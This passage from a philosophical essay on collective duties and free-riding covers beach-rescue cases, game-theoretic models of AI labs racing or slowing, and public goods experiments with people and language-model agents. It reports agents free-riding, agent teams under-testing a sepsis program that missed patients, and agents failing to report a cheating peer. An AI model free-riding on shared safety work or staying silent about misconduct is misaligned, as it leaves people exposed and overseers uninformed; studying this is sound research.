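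The problem seems manageable on the beach, because the swimmer's life gives each person a reason to be ready even before we decide whether the group has a duty. It is harder when a group could do something worthwhile but optional, such as putting on a free concert. We would then need to know whether the group has to do it before we could say that its members must be ready.

### Too lazy to begin

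Aas tests his view against Collins's on a beach where everyone is unconscionably lazy. They could have saved the swimmer fairly easily, but nobody does anything and she drowns. His three questions still get the answer yes, because they concern what the beachgoers would do if they were ready, and laziness doesn't affect that. The philosophers disagree about who had the duty to save her and what each beachgoer did wrong:

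| | Who had a duty to save the swimmer | What each lazy beachgoer did wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Held** | The group, if it was clear what to do | Shared in the group's failure, or failed to help organise it |
| **Collins** | Nobody, until they formed a collective | Took no steps to form one |
| **Lawford-Smith** | Nobody, until they formed a collective | Did not respond to the others or signal to them |
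| **Schwenkenbecher** | The beachgoers, jointly | Failed in a duty shared with the others |
| **Aas** | The group | Was not ready to help if the others would |

Aas objects that if everybody is lazy, nobody could expect to achieve anything by trying to organise the others, so it is hard to see how Collins can say that anyone had a duty to try. Lawford-Smith's reply is that although forming a chain takes several people, anybody can signal alone, usually with very little effort. A nod in answer to a raised eyebrow may be enough. She makes exceptions for cases where signalling is dangerous or bound to fail, but the beachgoers don't know that everyone else is lazy. A woman lying on her towel would normally have to call out to discover it.

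Suppose, though, that she does know, because the same people ignored another swimmer an hour earlier. Calling out would then be pointless, and Collins has little to accuse her of, even if she wouldn't have called out anyway. If everyone on the beach has the same evidence, they all excuse one another from organising, much as the tow-truck crew excused one another from working. Aas can still blame each of them for not being ready. But his view is less useful to someone deciding what to do, because he requires people to help organise only if others will too. If nobody has moved yet, Collins would tell the woman to start organising, whereas Aas would tell her to be ready to.

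If the woman runs from towel to towel asking for help and nobody joins her, she is in the same position as Schmid's willing passenger. Björnsson describes a similar case in *Collective Obligations and Collective Responsibility* (2019), where three adults on a beach could save all the children in danger if they worked together. If the other two are reluctant, the third has no duty to help save all the children, because she can't. She may still have a duty to try quickly to recruit the others before turning to her own child.

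Olle Blomberg and Björn Petersson, writing in Campbell and Torpman's collection, accept that a group can break a duty even when some or all of its members have done nothing wrong individually. It may then seem unfair to blame the group, because its members are the ones who will feel guilty. They answer that an innocent member can fittingly feel guilt from the group's point of view, about what *we* ought to have done, as long as she could identify with the group at the time. That seems plausible for colleagues who have worked together for years, but it seems a lot to ask of someone who spent ten minutes pleading with strangers on a beach to help.

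Even so, her shouting can change what the others owe. Schwenkenbecher observes that one person can create a joint duty just by asking for help, because the request gives the other person evidence that she is willing and that they could act together. A man who was dozing or thought nobody else cared loses that excuse once she speaks to him. *The Epistemology of Group Duties* suggests settling what people know before asking what type of group they belong to. Schwenkenbecher recalls a trail ride on which her friend Jane had a bad fall, and she and the other rider, Alice, stopped and jumped off. Neither of them seems to have needed to decide first whether they were a collective.

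### Leaving others to organise

A beachgoer can be willing to join the chain and still free-ride. He stays on his towel while somebody else runs along the beach, persuades people to help and decides where the chain should start, and then he joins it. He does his part in the rescue but none of the organising that the rescue required. Unlike a guard who only pretends to be ready, he is sincere, as he shows by joining the chain.

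Organising is a public good for the willing people on the beach. One person's call is useful to everyone who hears it, including people who would have hated to make it. But the caller may look foolish, be ignored, or end up in the most dangerous position. Lawford-Smith notes that several people might be willing in principle to stop an assault and still hang back, because nobody wants to be closest to the attacker.

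One call may be enough, so each person can hope that somebody else will make it, and a bigger crowd makes this hope more reasonable. If each of 10 people on the beach has an independent 20 per cent chance of calling out, somebody will call out about 89 per cent of the time. If there are 100 people, and each is so confident in the others that his own chance falls to 1 per cent, somebody will call out only about 63 per cent of the time.

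Aas makes the duty to organise conditional, so he has difficulty faulting the man on the towel, who would have helped to organise if someone had asked. Collins can say that the man should have taken a step himself, even if the swimmer survives. But her later principle requires people to respond to one another, and the man may reply that he was watching to see what the others would do.

Sometimes that is a good reply. In another of Björnsson's cases, the other two adults will gladly do what is needed, so the third has no duty to help. Similarly, a man who stays on his towel because others are already organising the chain may be right not to get in their way. A man who stays there hoping that someone else will start looks the same to the people around him, but he soon loses his excuse, because after several seconds of silence he has good evidence that nobody else is going to call out.

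## Two AI developers deciding whether to slow down: the assurance game

The man on the towel may have wanted the swimmer saved as much as anyone. On the assurance view, people like him mainly need better information about one another.

The idea comes from economics. In *Isolation, Assurance and the Social Rate of Discount*, Sen (1967) discussed how much people should save for the future and distinguished an isolation paradox from an assurance problem. In the isolation paradox, each person would rather not save more, whatever the others do, although everyone would be better off if everyone saved more. In the assurance problem, each person would save more if she could be sure that the others would too.

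The first has the structure of a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each party does best by not cooperating, whatever the others do, though all would be better off if all cooperated. The second gave its name to the *assurance game*, in which each party does best by cooperating if the others cooperate, and by not cooperating if they don't. It is also called the stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. Any of them can leave to catch a hare alone, and a hunter who expects the others to leave does better by leaving too.

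### How sure a developer needs to be

Suppose two frontier developers must each decide whether to slow down, so that safety research can catch up, or to keep racing. The table lists the value of each outcome to developer A, then to developer B, counting everything each developer cares about.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B slows, A does better by slowing too (4 rather than 3), because the added danger of racing alone outweighs the extra customers it would bring. If B races, A does better by racing too (2 rather than 0).

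Let *p* be the probability, in A's opinion, that B will slow. A can then expect

- 4*p* from slowing
- 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), which is 2 + *p*, from racing

A should slow if it thinks B is more than two-thirds likely to slow, because 4*p* is then more than 2 + *p*. If A thinks the chance is only 50%, slowing is worth 2 and racing is worth 2.5, so A races. B may reason the same way, in which case both race and get 2 each, even though neither was greedy and both wanted the 4 they would have got by slowing together.

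A joint slowdown is harder to reach with more developers. Suppose there are five and the slowdown works only if all of them join, so a developer that slows gets 4 if all the others do and 0 if any of them races. A racer gets 3 if the other four all slow and 2 otherwise. For slowing to be worthwhile, a developer must be at least two-thirds sure that all four of the others will slow. If they decide independently and each slows with probability *q*, then *q*⁴ must be at least two-thirds, so *q* must be at least about 90 per cent. If each were only 80 per cent likely to slow, all four would do so just 41 per cent of the time. But developers watch one another, so their decisions probably aren't independent. If the other four were certain to move together, a two-thirds chance that they would slow would be enough, as with two developers.

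Making it worse to slow alone also raises the confidence that A needs. If slowing alone were worth −6 instead of 0, A would have to be 89 per cent sure of B. It would still be an assurance game, though, because a developer that was certain of its rival would slow. To change the game, we have to change what A gets by racing while B slows. At 3.9 instead of 3, A must be 95 per cent sure. At 5, the game is a prisoner's dilemma:

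| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

Racing is now worth 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 3*p*, which is more than the 4*p* from slowing, whatever the probability. No assurance about B is enough to make A slow, because even if A were certain that B would slow, it would get 5 by racing and 4 by slowing.

### Which game is the AI race?

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield observed in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that a stag hunt is easier to solve than a prisoner's dilemma, so it matters which one developers are in. Axios, in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), calls their position "the classic prisoner's dilemma", because AI may be safer if everyone slows together but a lab that slows alone risks defeat. Both are also true in a stag hunt. Which game the labs are in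 depends on how a lab would do by racing while the others slowed, which Axios doesn't discuss.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post by a philosophy teacher on the forum LessWrong, supplies the missing number. If neither side builds a superintelligent AI, each gets 0. If one side builds it, there is a probability *q* that it loses control, at a cost of *D* to both sides. Otherwise the builder gains *W* and the other side loses *W*. If both build, each has an even chance of winning. Building while the other side holds back is therefore worth (1 − *q*)*W* − *qD*. When this is positive, the race is a prisoner's dilemma. It is negative, and the race is a stag hunt, when

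*q* > *W* / (*W* + *D*)

If losing control is 9 times as bad as winning is good, the cutoff is a 10 per cent risk. The author concludes that, above the cutoff, game theory does not rule out an agreement not to build, and that "the hard part is verification and assurance".

Building enough trust is very hard near the cutoff. With the same payoffs, a side should hold back only if its confidence that the other will hold back too is above (1 − *q*)*W* / *qD*. When *D* is 9 times *W*, that means complete certainty at a 10 per cent risk, 63 per cent confidence at 15 per cent, and 44 per cent at 20 per cent. Two governments that both put the risk at 11 per cent would be in a stag hunt, but they would need to trust each other almost completely.

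The author replies to people who think no agreement could hold. The post quotes Hunter Ash, who argues that deterrence can't work unless the risk of doom is well above 50 per cent, because a side that has held back has nothing to retaliate with when its rival switches on an AI built in secret. That is a good reason to demand strong evidence before holding back, but it concerns how bad it is to be the only one to do so. Making that outcome worse doesn't turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, though a large enough prize for winning can. A reader of the post objected that, for an individual decision-maker, building superintelligence quickly could be the difference between dying of old age and living more or less for ever. If winning is as good as losing control is bad, the cutoff rises to 50 per cent.

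Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, allow the prize to vary and one state to start ahead of the other. They assume that a state which races and wins has a 15 per cent chance of losing control. When two evenly matched states are in a winner-take-all contest, with little uncertainty about what it takes to win, each state's best choice under their formulas depends on how the harm from losing control compares with the value of a safe win. If the harm is less than about 1.6 times that value, each state should race whatever the other does. Between about 1.6 and 8.9 times, each should pause if the other will. Above that, each should pause even if the other races. The first threshold falls to about 0.8 if, when nobody loses control, the loser still gets 30 per cent of what the winner gets.

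When the states are unequal, there are also cases where the leader should pause and the laggard should race. In those cases, assuring the laggard that the leader will pause won't persuade it to pause too, because it sees a chance to overtake.

In models of rivalry between states, cooperation tends to become more feasible as the danger of racing grows. Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence is so dangerous that it is a "trust dilemma", another name for the assurance game. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, find that two countries are likely to speed up when the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risks. When the risks are greater, they may still speed up, but cooperation becomes more stable. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General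 Intelligence*, starts with a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China end up sabotaging each other, and finds that adding existential risk to the model could create conditions for cooperation.

### What changes when rivals can see each other

The LessWrong author and Roussel and colleagues assume that each side chooses once, without seeing the other's choice. Real developers can respond to each other, which can make cooperation possible even in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the developers in the second table choose repeatedly, see each other's last choice, and after each round have an even chance of playing another. One policy is to slow until the other developer races, and then to race in every later round. Two developers that follow this policy can expect 8 each, since they get 4 a round for an average of two rounds. A developer that always races against this policy gets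 5 in the first round and 2 in each later round, for an expected total of 7, and leaves its rival with 2. Two that always race can expect 4 each. Racing is therefore no longer the better choice against a rival that follows the first policy. The choice between the two policies is an assurance game, in which each developer again happens to need two-thirds confidence that the other will follow the first policy.

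The economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, work this out for two firms that can change speed at any moment. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and a disaster that ends both firms' profits is possible only while the leading firm's capabilities are ahead of it. *Pacing* means deliberately slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up. Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them, and *g* the speed of safety research as a fraction of the firms' top speed. What happens depends on the effective hazard, which is the constant rate of disaster that would make all-out racing worth what it actually is:

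- below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the firms race
- between that and (1 − *g*)α, racing and pacing are both stable
- above (1 − *g*)α, pacing is stable and all-out racing isn't

With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = ½, the two limits are 0.5 and 1. At a hazard of 0.9, firms that start level do better if both pace (0.40 each) than if both race (0.345 each). But a firm that expects its rival to race regardless will race too.

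Below the lower limit, the firms aren't in a prisoner's dilemma either. Both make more money if they both race than if they both slow down, so neither wants a joint slowdown. Game theorists call this Deadlock. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a race of this kind, in which two unsafe developers get 2 each per round and two safe ones get 1 each. Safety becomes better for both over the whole race only if the accumulated risk can exceed about 13 per cent. A Deadlock between AI companies is unlikely to reassure anyone else, because the payoffs leave out harm to other people.

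In Fudenberg and Koh's middle case, pacing depends on firms seeing each other's capabilities. If firms can hide new capabilities for a while before deploying them, one can race in secret and build a lead that its rival can't erase by racing later. Pacing then survives only if the delay is short enough or the risk is high enough. Repeated dealings don't always help, and in Root's models they strengthen the incentives to compete.

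Even in an assurance game, each firm may want the other to stop first. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), stopping is permanent, and a firm learns that its rival has stopped only after a random delay. A firm can avoid being the only one to stop by racing until it has proof that its rival has stopped. Fudenberg and Koh call this free-riding, and faster detection can encourage it because a firm loses less by waiting. In their worked example, each firm believes there is about an 8 per cent chance that its rival is the kind that would ever stop. When detection is slow, two willing firms can stop together on an agreed date. When it is somewhat faster, each prefers to wait for proof, so neither stops. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when detection is much faster.

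Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, is more pessimistic. Three labs each choose a fixed share of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. A catastrophe at any lab ruins all three, but the lab that gets ahead is more likely to win the commercial prize. A lab that speeds up therefore counts only a third of the danger it adds and keeps the whole head start. Acting alone, a lab will accept another month's delay only if that cuts the cumulative hazard, a running total of the monthly risk, by about 0.083. Under a rule binding all three labs, a cut of 0.0025 would justify the month. In Gan's main scenario, racing takes 18 months and carries a 75 per cent risk of catastrophe, while the common rule takes 69 months and carries a 6 per cent risk. Yet Gan argues that a voluntary pledge to go at the common pace "would not hold", since each lab would gain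 by speeding up.

Even such a large risk doesn't produce an assurance game in Gan's model, partly because the labs can choose any speed. When all of them are going slowly, a lab that goes slightly faster adds only a little danger, whereas in the simpler models it can only pause or race at full speed. The labs also set their speeds for the whole race, so none can respond if a rival cheats. The strength of the temptation to go faster is partly an assumption, because Gan adjusts the contest until the labs devote half their computing power to capability research. But competition might produce similar behaviour in other ways. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that above a critical market size, firms race even though they can expect achieving artificial general intelligence to leave them worse off.

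None of this establishes which game real developers are in. That depends on how much a company expects to gain from a lead, how likely it thinks a catastrophe is, how much it would mind one, and how soon its rivals would notice if it cheated. Companies probably differ on all of these, so one may be in an assurance game while its closest competitor is in a prisoner's dilemma.

### What assurance leaves out

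The assurance view and the readiness view can be combined. Aas gives no formula for how confident in the others a ready member must be before she acts, but the payoffs in the first table imply a threshold. A developer with those payoffs that is ready to slow down should do so once it is two-thirds sure that its rival will too.

We can't tell from the table whether anyone has done wrong. Suppose both developers are racing, both are content with a payoff of 2, and neither has ever asked whether the other would slow. On the assurance view, neither is making a mistake, because each is making its best reply to what the other is doing. On this view, a developer in the second table also does nothing wrong by taking 5 while its rival gets 0. On the readiness view, if the two have a collective obligation to slow, a developer that wouldn't slow even if it were sure its rival would too has already failed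 in its duty.

A defender of the assurance view can reply that this sort of blame achieves nothing. If both developers want the 4 and know enough about each other, they will slow down without any sense of duty. They need *verification*, which means checking, in ways the parties accept, that others have done what they promised. If a developer would rather have the 5, blame is unlikely to stop it. It would be better to fine any developer that races while the other slows. A fine of 2 brings the 5 back down to 3, and it works even on developers that have no scruples. This is broadly Hobbes's answer to free-riding, that a power able to punish can make cooperation serve each person's own interest.

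I think the defender is right about what would usually get a company to slow down, but somebody has to set up the inspections and the fines. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, penalties replace one free-rider problem with a more tolerable one, because people must now pay for the policing. Suppose that inspections would give the two developers in the first table all the assurance they need. If the inspections cost 1, either developer would gain by paying for them alone, since it would end up with 3 instead of 2, but each would rather the other paid. If they cost 3, neither would pay alone, although both would gain by splitting the bill. The beachgoers have the same problem over who will organise the chain. The assurance view doesn't require anybody to begin, but Collins's duty to take steps towards organising a group does.

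Duty can also change the game, because the payoffs depend on what the developers care about. Gan leaves out losses to people outside the labs, and Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms took such losses into account. If concern for everyone else lowered the developer's payoff from racing alone from 5 to 3, it would face the payoffs in the first table without any fine.

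### Passing off greed as doubt

A third kind of free-riding is possible because outsiders can't see a developer's payoffs. A developer that would get 5 by racing alone can claim that it would get only 3, and that it would slow if it were sure its rivals would too. A developer in an assurance game also races when it isn't sure, so racing is consistent with the claim. If a rival believes the claim and slows, the lying developer gets 5. If the rival keeps racing, the lying developer gets 2 and can blame the rival for the race.

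Like Caligula's insincere guard, the developer has to lie about what it would do, but it can mix the lie with true statements. Its doubts about its rivals may be genuine and well supported, yet they aren't why it is racing, because it would race even without them.

One way to expose the pretence is to ask the developer in advance what evidence would be enough, and then provide it. A developer with the payoffs in the first table should slow down once it is more than two-thirds sure that the other will, while a pretender will have to find a new reason for doubt. Another way is to propose the fine for racing alone, or to ask the developer to let inspectors in. A developer that really wouldn't race alone has little to lose by agreeing to either, whereas a pretender would give up the outcome it hopes for.

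An honest developer can fail these tests. It may refuse inspectors because it fears for its trade secrets, or refuse a fine because it doesn't trust whoever would impose it. If it would get 3.9 by racing alone, it does need to be 95 per cent sure, and its demands for more evidence will look much like a pretender's. The people who run a company may not know which table describes their situation either, and they could easily believe the more flattering one.

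A developer can also misdescribe the game in the opposite way, by calling an assurance game a prisoner's dilemma. This implies that no evidence about its rivals could make slowing sensible, so negotiating or paying for inspections would be pointless. That excuse suits a company that would slow if its rivals did but doesn't want the trouble of finding out whether they would.

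## Public goods experiments with people and with AI agents

Outsiders can't see what a company would gain by racing, so they struggle to tell whether it races because it doubts others will hold back or because it is greedy. In a laboratory, economists can set the payoffs in money, ask people what they would do if others contributed, and make their answers binding. Researchers have since run similar games with AI agents.

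### The public goods game

In a standard version, four players each start with 20 tokens, which are worth money at the end. Each player decides how many to put into a common project and keeps the rest. Every token in the project pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four players, including anyone who put in nothing. A player who contributes *g* tokens when contributions total *G* ends with 20 − *g* + 0.4*G*.

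Giving a token costs the giver 1 and pays her back 0.4, so she loses 0.6 whatever the others do. But the four players together get 1.6 for it. The table shows what one player earns by giving everything or nothing:

| | She gives 20 | She gives 0 |
|---|---|---|
| **The others give 20 each** | 32 | 44 |
| **The others give 0** | 8 | 20 |

In either case she is 12 tokens better off if she gives nothing. But if all four reason this way, they get 20 each instead of the 32 they would get if everyone gave everything. If only the money counts, the game is a four-person prisoner's dilemma. Giving is also divisible, since each token adds the same amount to the group's total however many others are given. By Edmundson's reasoning, a player who owed the group a contribution couldn't put it off until the others had contributed.

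Players may care about more than money, though. Someone who hates being the sucker but also dislikes taking advantage of people might give if the others give and keep her tokens if they don't. Economists call her a *conditional cooperator*, and for her the game is an assurance game.

### What people would give if others gave

Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, had 44 students in Zurich play this game once, in groups of four. Each student first chose a single contribution, then filled in a table stating how much she would give for each average contribution by the other three, from 0 to 20. A die roll then determined whose table would count in each group. If the other three had first chosen 4, 6 and 8, their average was 6, and she contributed the amount she had written next to 6.

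Any of the 21 entries could cost a student real money, so she had a reason to take them all seriously. Nobody played twice, so she couldn't hope that generosity would earn her more in a later round. The students had to commit to their entries in advance, which economists call the strategy method. This supplies the kind of evidence that Caligula's guards lacked about one another.

Of the 44 students, 22 were conditional cooperators, who gave more when the others gave more. Thirteen, about 30 per cent, wrote 0 in every row, so they would have kept everything even if the other three had given everything. Six roughly matched the others' contributions up to 10 tokens, then gave less as the others gave more. The remaining three fitted none of these patterns. Assurance that the others would give would therefore have persuaded about half of the students to give more, but not the 13 who wrote 0 in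 every row.

When Fischbacher and colleagues asked the students to fill in a hypothetical table after the game, the answers were almost identical. Axel Ockenfels had got similar results from a comparable design. Later experiments in and outside the laboratory have also found that many people cooperate if others do. In one variation with different payoffs, most of the strong conditional cooperators still matched others token for token, but only where matching left the whole group better off, so they were apparently responding to what their tokens would achieve and not just copying.

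### Matching at a discount

Only four of the 22 conditional cooperators matched the others' contributions exactly. Most of the rest deviated in their own favour, and only 11.9 per cent of the entries across all their tables were higher than what the others gave. Fischbacher and colleagues call this a "self-serving bias" and suggest that it helps explain why contributions fall in almost all public goods experiments that last several rounds.

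Suppose four players start by giving 10 tokens each. In every later round, each looks at what the other three gave on average in the round before and gives 10 per cent less. They give 9 each, then 8.1, then 7.3, although each of them has nearly matched the others every time. If one of the four never gives anything, the other three fall much faster, because his zero pulls down the average that they are matching. After five rounds of this, each cooperator gives:

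| | Cooperators match exactly | Cooperators give 10% less |
|---|---|---|
| **Four cooperators** | 10.0 | 5.9 |
| **Three cooperators, one free-rider** | 1.3 | 0.8 |

The free-rider does most of the damage, but the discount is enough to make contributions fall without him.

This is a fourth, modest kind of free-riding. A player who gives 9 when the others give 10 gains 0.6 of a token, and each of the others loses 0.4. He can truthfully say that he gives if others give, and anyone who complains about one missing token will sound petty. But the others take his 9 into account when they decide what to give next. More assurance doesn't help, because he gives less than the others even when he knows exactly what they are giving. A fixed standard, such as half of one's tokens, would work better because a small shortfall in one round wouldn't lower what people expect in the next.

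The discount is harder to see when contributions aren't made in tokens. If two companies agree to match each other's work on safety, each has to judge how much the other's work is worth, and can easily judge it a little low. Even an honest player who underestimates what the others gave by a tenth will cause the same decline.

### What this implies about duty

Half of the students gave if others gave, and 13 filled their tables with zeros, but this doesn't show that it is right to give conditionally or to keep everything. The students may have owed each other nothing, since they were strangers dividing an experimenter's money. How people behave can still be relevant to duty, because what someone owes may depend on what others are likely to do.

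Aas excuses a member who is reasonably uncertain that enough others will act. If people were like these students, there would be only about a 35 per cent chance that none of three strangers was a complete free-rider, so a player who needed all three would have good reason for doubt. Aas also makes a group's duty depend on what its members' readiness would achieve. If being ready just means matching what the others gave last time, a group of ready people could still end up giving very little, so readiness needs to include some idea of how much each member should give.

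### Reasoning models that free-ride

In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues had seven copies of the same language model play a public goods game for 15 rounds. Each round, every agent chose one of two projects and received 20 tokens. Each project multiplied the tokens contributed to it by 1.6 and divided the result equally among its members. In one project, members could also spend tokens to reward or fine each other. The prompt explained the rules without telling the agents what to aim for.

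Some of the models were "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. These are the results for most of the models:

| | Average contribution | Contributions of 5 or less |
|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3.3-70B** | 18.7 | 0% |
| **GPT-4o** | 13.7 | 0% |
| **o3-mini, high reasoning** | 12.6 | 30% |
| **o3-mini, medium reasoning** | 11.1 | 0% |
| **o3-mini, low reasoning** | 9.3 | 7% |
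| **o1-preview** | 9.2 | 51% |
| **o1-mini** | 5.4 | 69% |

The first two are ordinary models and the rest are reasoning models. Free-riding did not benefit the o1-mini agents as a group. They earned an average of 39.8 tokens a round, while the GPT-4o agents earned 48.1. The o1-mini agents would have earned 52 if they had all contributed everything. In one explanation, an o1-mini agent wrote that "the optimal strategy to maximize personal gain in this setting is to free-ride".

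The evidence that reasoning itself makes models less cooperative is weaker than the paper's title suggests. With more reasoning, o3-mini contributed more on average, but a larger share of its contributions were very low. The results for o1-preview and for o3-mini at its high reasoning setting each come from a single run.

All of these models are now old, and some newer ones cooperate more while others cooperate less. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on 38 games. In games that set private gain against the common good, cooperation ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. Over successive versions, cooperation fell from 50.3 per cent to 1.5 per cent among OpenAI's small models and rose from 8.3 per cent to 56.8 per cent among Google's Flash models.

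Several of the newer models are conditional cooperators. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8 per cent of the time after its partner had cooperated and 4.5 per cent after its partner had defected. For Gemini 3 Flash, the figures were 83.6 and 0.3 per cent. But in a repeated game, cooperation may just be a way to keep the other player cooperating. The Zurich experiment excluded this motive by having people play only once. The last of the ten rounds partly tests for it, since nobody can retaliate afterwards. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time up to the ninth round and never in the tenth, while Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 56.9 per cent of the time in the tenth.

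The same model can behave very differently in another game. Llama-3.3-70B gave more than any other model in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, but in Affonso's games it cooperated only 14.3 per cent of the time after a partner had cooperated and 22.2 per cent after a partner had defected.

### Reaching a shared target

When every player in a group is a copy of one generous model, an agent that gives because the others give looks the same as one that always gives. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, tried to separate the two with a threshold game. Six players start with 40 units each, and in each of ten rounds every player can put 0, 2 or 4 into a pool. If the pool reaches 120, everyone keeps what they have left. If it doesn't, they all lose everything with probability *p*.

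A fair share is 20 units, which leaves each player with 20. If nobody gives anything, each can expect 40(1 − *p*). The group therefore does better by reaching the target when *p* is above one half. When people played this game in an earlier study, half of the groups got the pool to 120 at a 90 per cent risk, and none did at 10 per cent.

The five models were Grok 4.20, GPT-5.6 Luna, Qwen3-235B, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. All but Grok gave roughly a fair share at every risk above zero, and Grok gave far more. At zero risk, giving helps nobody, yet only GPT-5.6 Luna gave nothing. When the prompt said that only an agent's own cash mattered, Claude and Gemini almost stopped giving at zero risk, but they still gave about 20 at a risk of 10 per cent. The models' apparent concern for the group may therefore be little more than a habit of splitting a target equally.

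The models responded more to their partners than to the risk. Claude gave about 8 units when playing with five scripted players who never gave anything, and it stopped once the target was out of reach. In the same setting, Qwen gave about 18 units before that point and another 12 after it. GPT-5.6 Luna gave only 10.5 units, about half of a fair share, when playing with five copies of Grok, which gives too much.

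Qwen agents also tended to give 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the tenth. That makes 18 units instead of 20, the same 10 per cent shortfall as before, but here it can ruin everyone. If the other five agents give exactly 20 each, the pool ends at 118, 2 short of the target. Groups of six Gemini agents never missed the target, but with one Qwen agent in place of a Gemini agent, they reached it in only 11 of 30 games. Because the others gave exactly their shares, the action had in effect become strictly joint. Groups of Claude or Grok agents could absorb the shortfall because they tended to give more than they had to.

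Language models have also had trouble sharing resources that can run out. According to *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), only a few models in an earlier simulation called GovSim sustained a shared fishery or pasture, mostly because the others failed to think through the long-term effects of taking too much. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents sharing a fishery could propose rules and vote on them. This raised how often all five survived by 22.5 percentage points when fish were plentiful, but gave no advantage when there were too few fish to keep them all alive.

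### Whether an agent reports a hazard

Safety work often means finding a problem that threatens someone else and telling them. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) turns this into a game for two agents. One of the second agent's options is unsafe, and only the first agent can find out which. To find out, the first agent must give up a reward of 0.35 and pay a fee. If it does, the team gains 1, and the first agent receives a share of that. With a fee of 0.10, the first agent gives up 0.45 in total, so it gains only if its share is above 45 per cent, even though the team is better off when it finds out.

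When Malenfant scripted the second agent so that a warning would always work, GPT-5.6 Sol followed its own interest almost perfectly. It never paid when its share was just below the break-even point and always paid when it was just above. Claude Opus 4.8 paid in 46.3 per cent of the cases where paying left it worse off, and Fable 5, also from Anthropic, in 97.9 per cent. All three models could work out which choice earned more, so a misunderstanding of the payoffs doesn't explain why Opus and Fable paid at a loss.

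Fable behaved differently when the other agent was free to choose. It paid 55.6 per cent of the time when the fee was zero and 5.6 per cent when the fee was 0.15. A ready member in Aas's sense might show the same pattern, paying only when sure that the other will do its part. But the two tests differ in other ways, so this is only one possible explanation.

In a larger team, an agent can also leave the checking to others. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Claude models to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. In the task, patients died if the program missed their sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases while keeping costs below a limit that made this impossible, so the agents had to choose between saving lives and staying under the limit. Either one agent did the whole job, or a manager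 divided it among eight programmers, all running on the same model.

With the three models that showed the largest differences, the teams' programs caught far fewer cases:

- Mythos Preview: 59 percentage points fewer than a single agent's program
- Opus 4.7: 36 points fewer
- Opus 4.6: 35 points fewer

For Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.1, the differences were about 1 and 5 points. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program on real data, to notice that it was missing patients, and to fix it once they noticed. Across all five models, a single agent's advantage was 24 points, but it shrank to 4 when Srinivasan and colleagues adjusted for these three behaviours. They didn't assign the behaviours at random, so this doesn't prove that the behaviours caused the difference. In a second task, recommending news articles, the same behaviours explained much less of the gap, and Mythos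 Preview, which had the largest gap in the first task, had the smallest.

It would be unfair to call all of this free-riding, because each programmer had been told to write one part of the program, and agents that ignore their instructions can be dangerous too. Like the beachgoers, the agents had no one whose job it was to act first. Letting them talk in a group chat helped only some of the models, and having them review each other's work did little. The most reliable remedy was to put one agent in charge of safety, with permission to change any part of the program, and give the whole team a written statement of the safety goals. This resembles Lawford-Smith's advice to set up a lifeguard service before anyone is drowning. It also makes the people who design the team responsible, as they should be if AI agents can't have duties of their own.

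Whether an agent reports another's misconduct also depends heavily on the model. In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026), agents worked in teams with a peer that cheated. The Claude models mentioned the cheating in 87 to 97 per cent of their final reports, and the other models in 20 per cent or fewer. Telling the agents to expect an auditor raised the overall rate only from 29 to 31 per cent.

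Refusing to take part in something unsafe seems more dependable than reporting it. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes agents trained on rewards for the group as a whole. In one scenario, engineers had to decide whether to sign a doctored safety report. At least 99 per cent refused at every training stage the researchers checked, but the share who also told the regulator fell from 68 per cent to between 36 and 38 per cent before recovering. An engineer who only refuses to sign avoids taking part in the wrongdoing, but the regulator won't learn about the hazard unless somebody else reports it.

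## A rescue in which some do nothing: whether the others must do more

When one player in a public goods game keeps his tokens, the others lose a little money, and few people would think they must pay his share as well as their own. It is harder to decide whether others must do more when lives are at stake. Suppose ten swimmers are drowning, and ten people on the beach can each rescue one fairly easily and a second with much more effort. If five of them walk away, the other five can save everyone only by each rescuing a second swimmer.

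The five who stay can't claim that helping is futile, because the action is divisible and each rescue saves a life whatever anyone else does. Even people who disagree about most other questions here agree that each of the five owes one rescue. But those rescues leave five swimmers in the water. Going back for one of them would be *taking up the slack*, which means doing more than one's fair share because others have done less than theirs.

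### Fair shares

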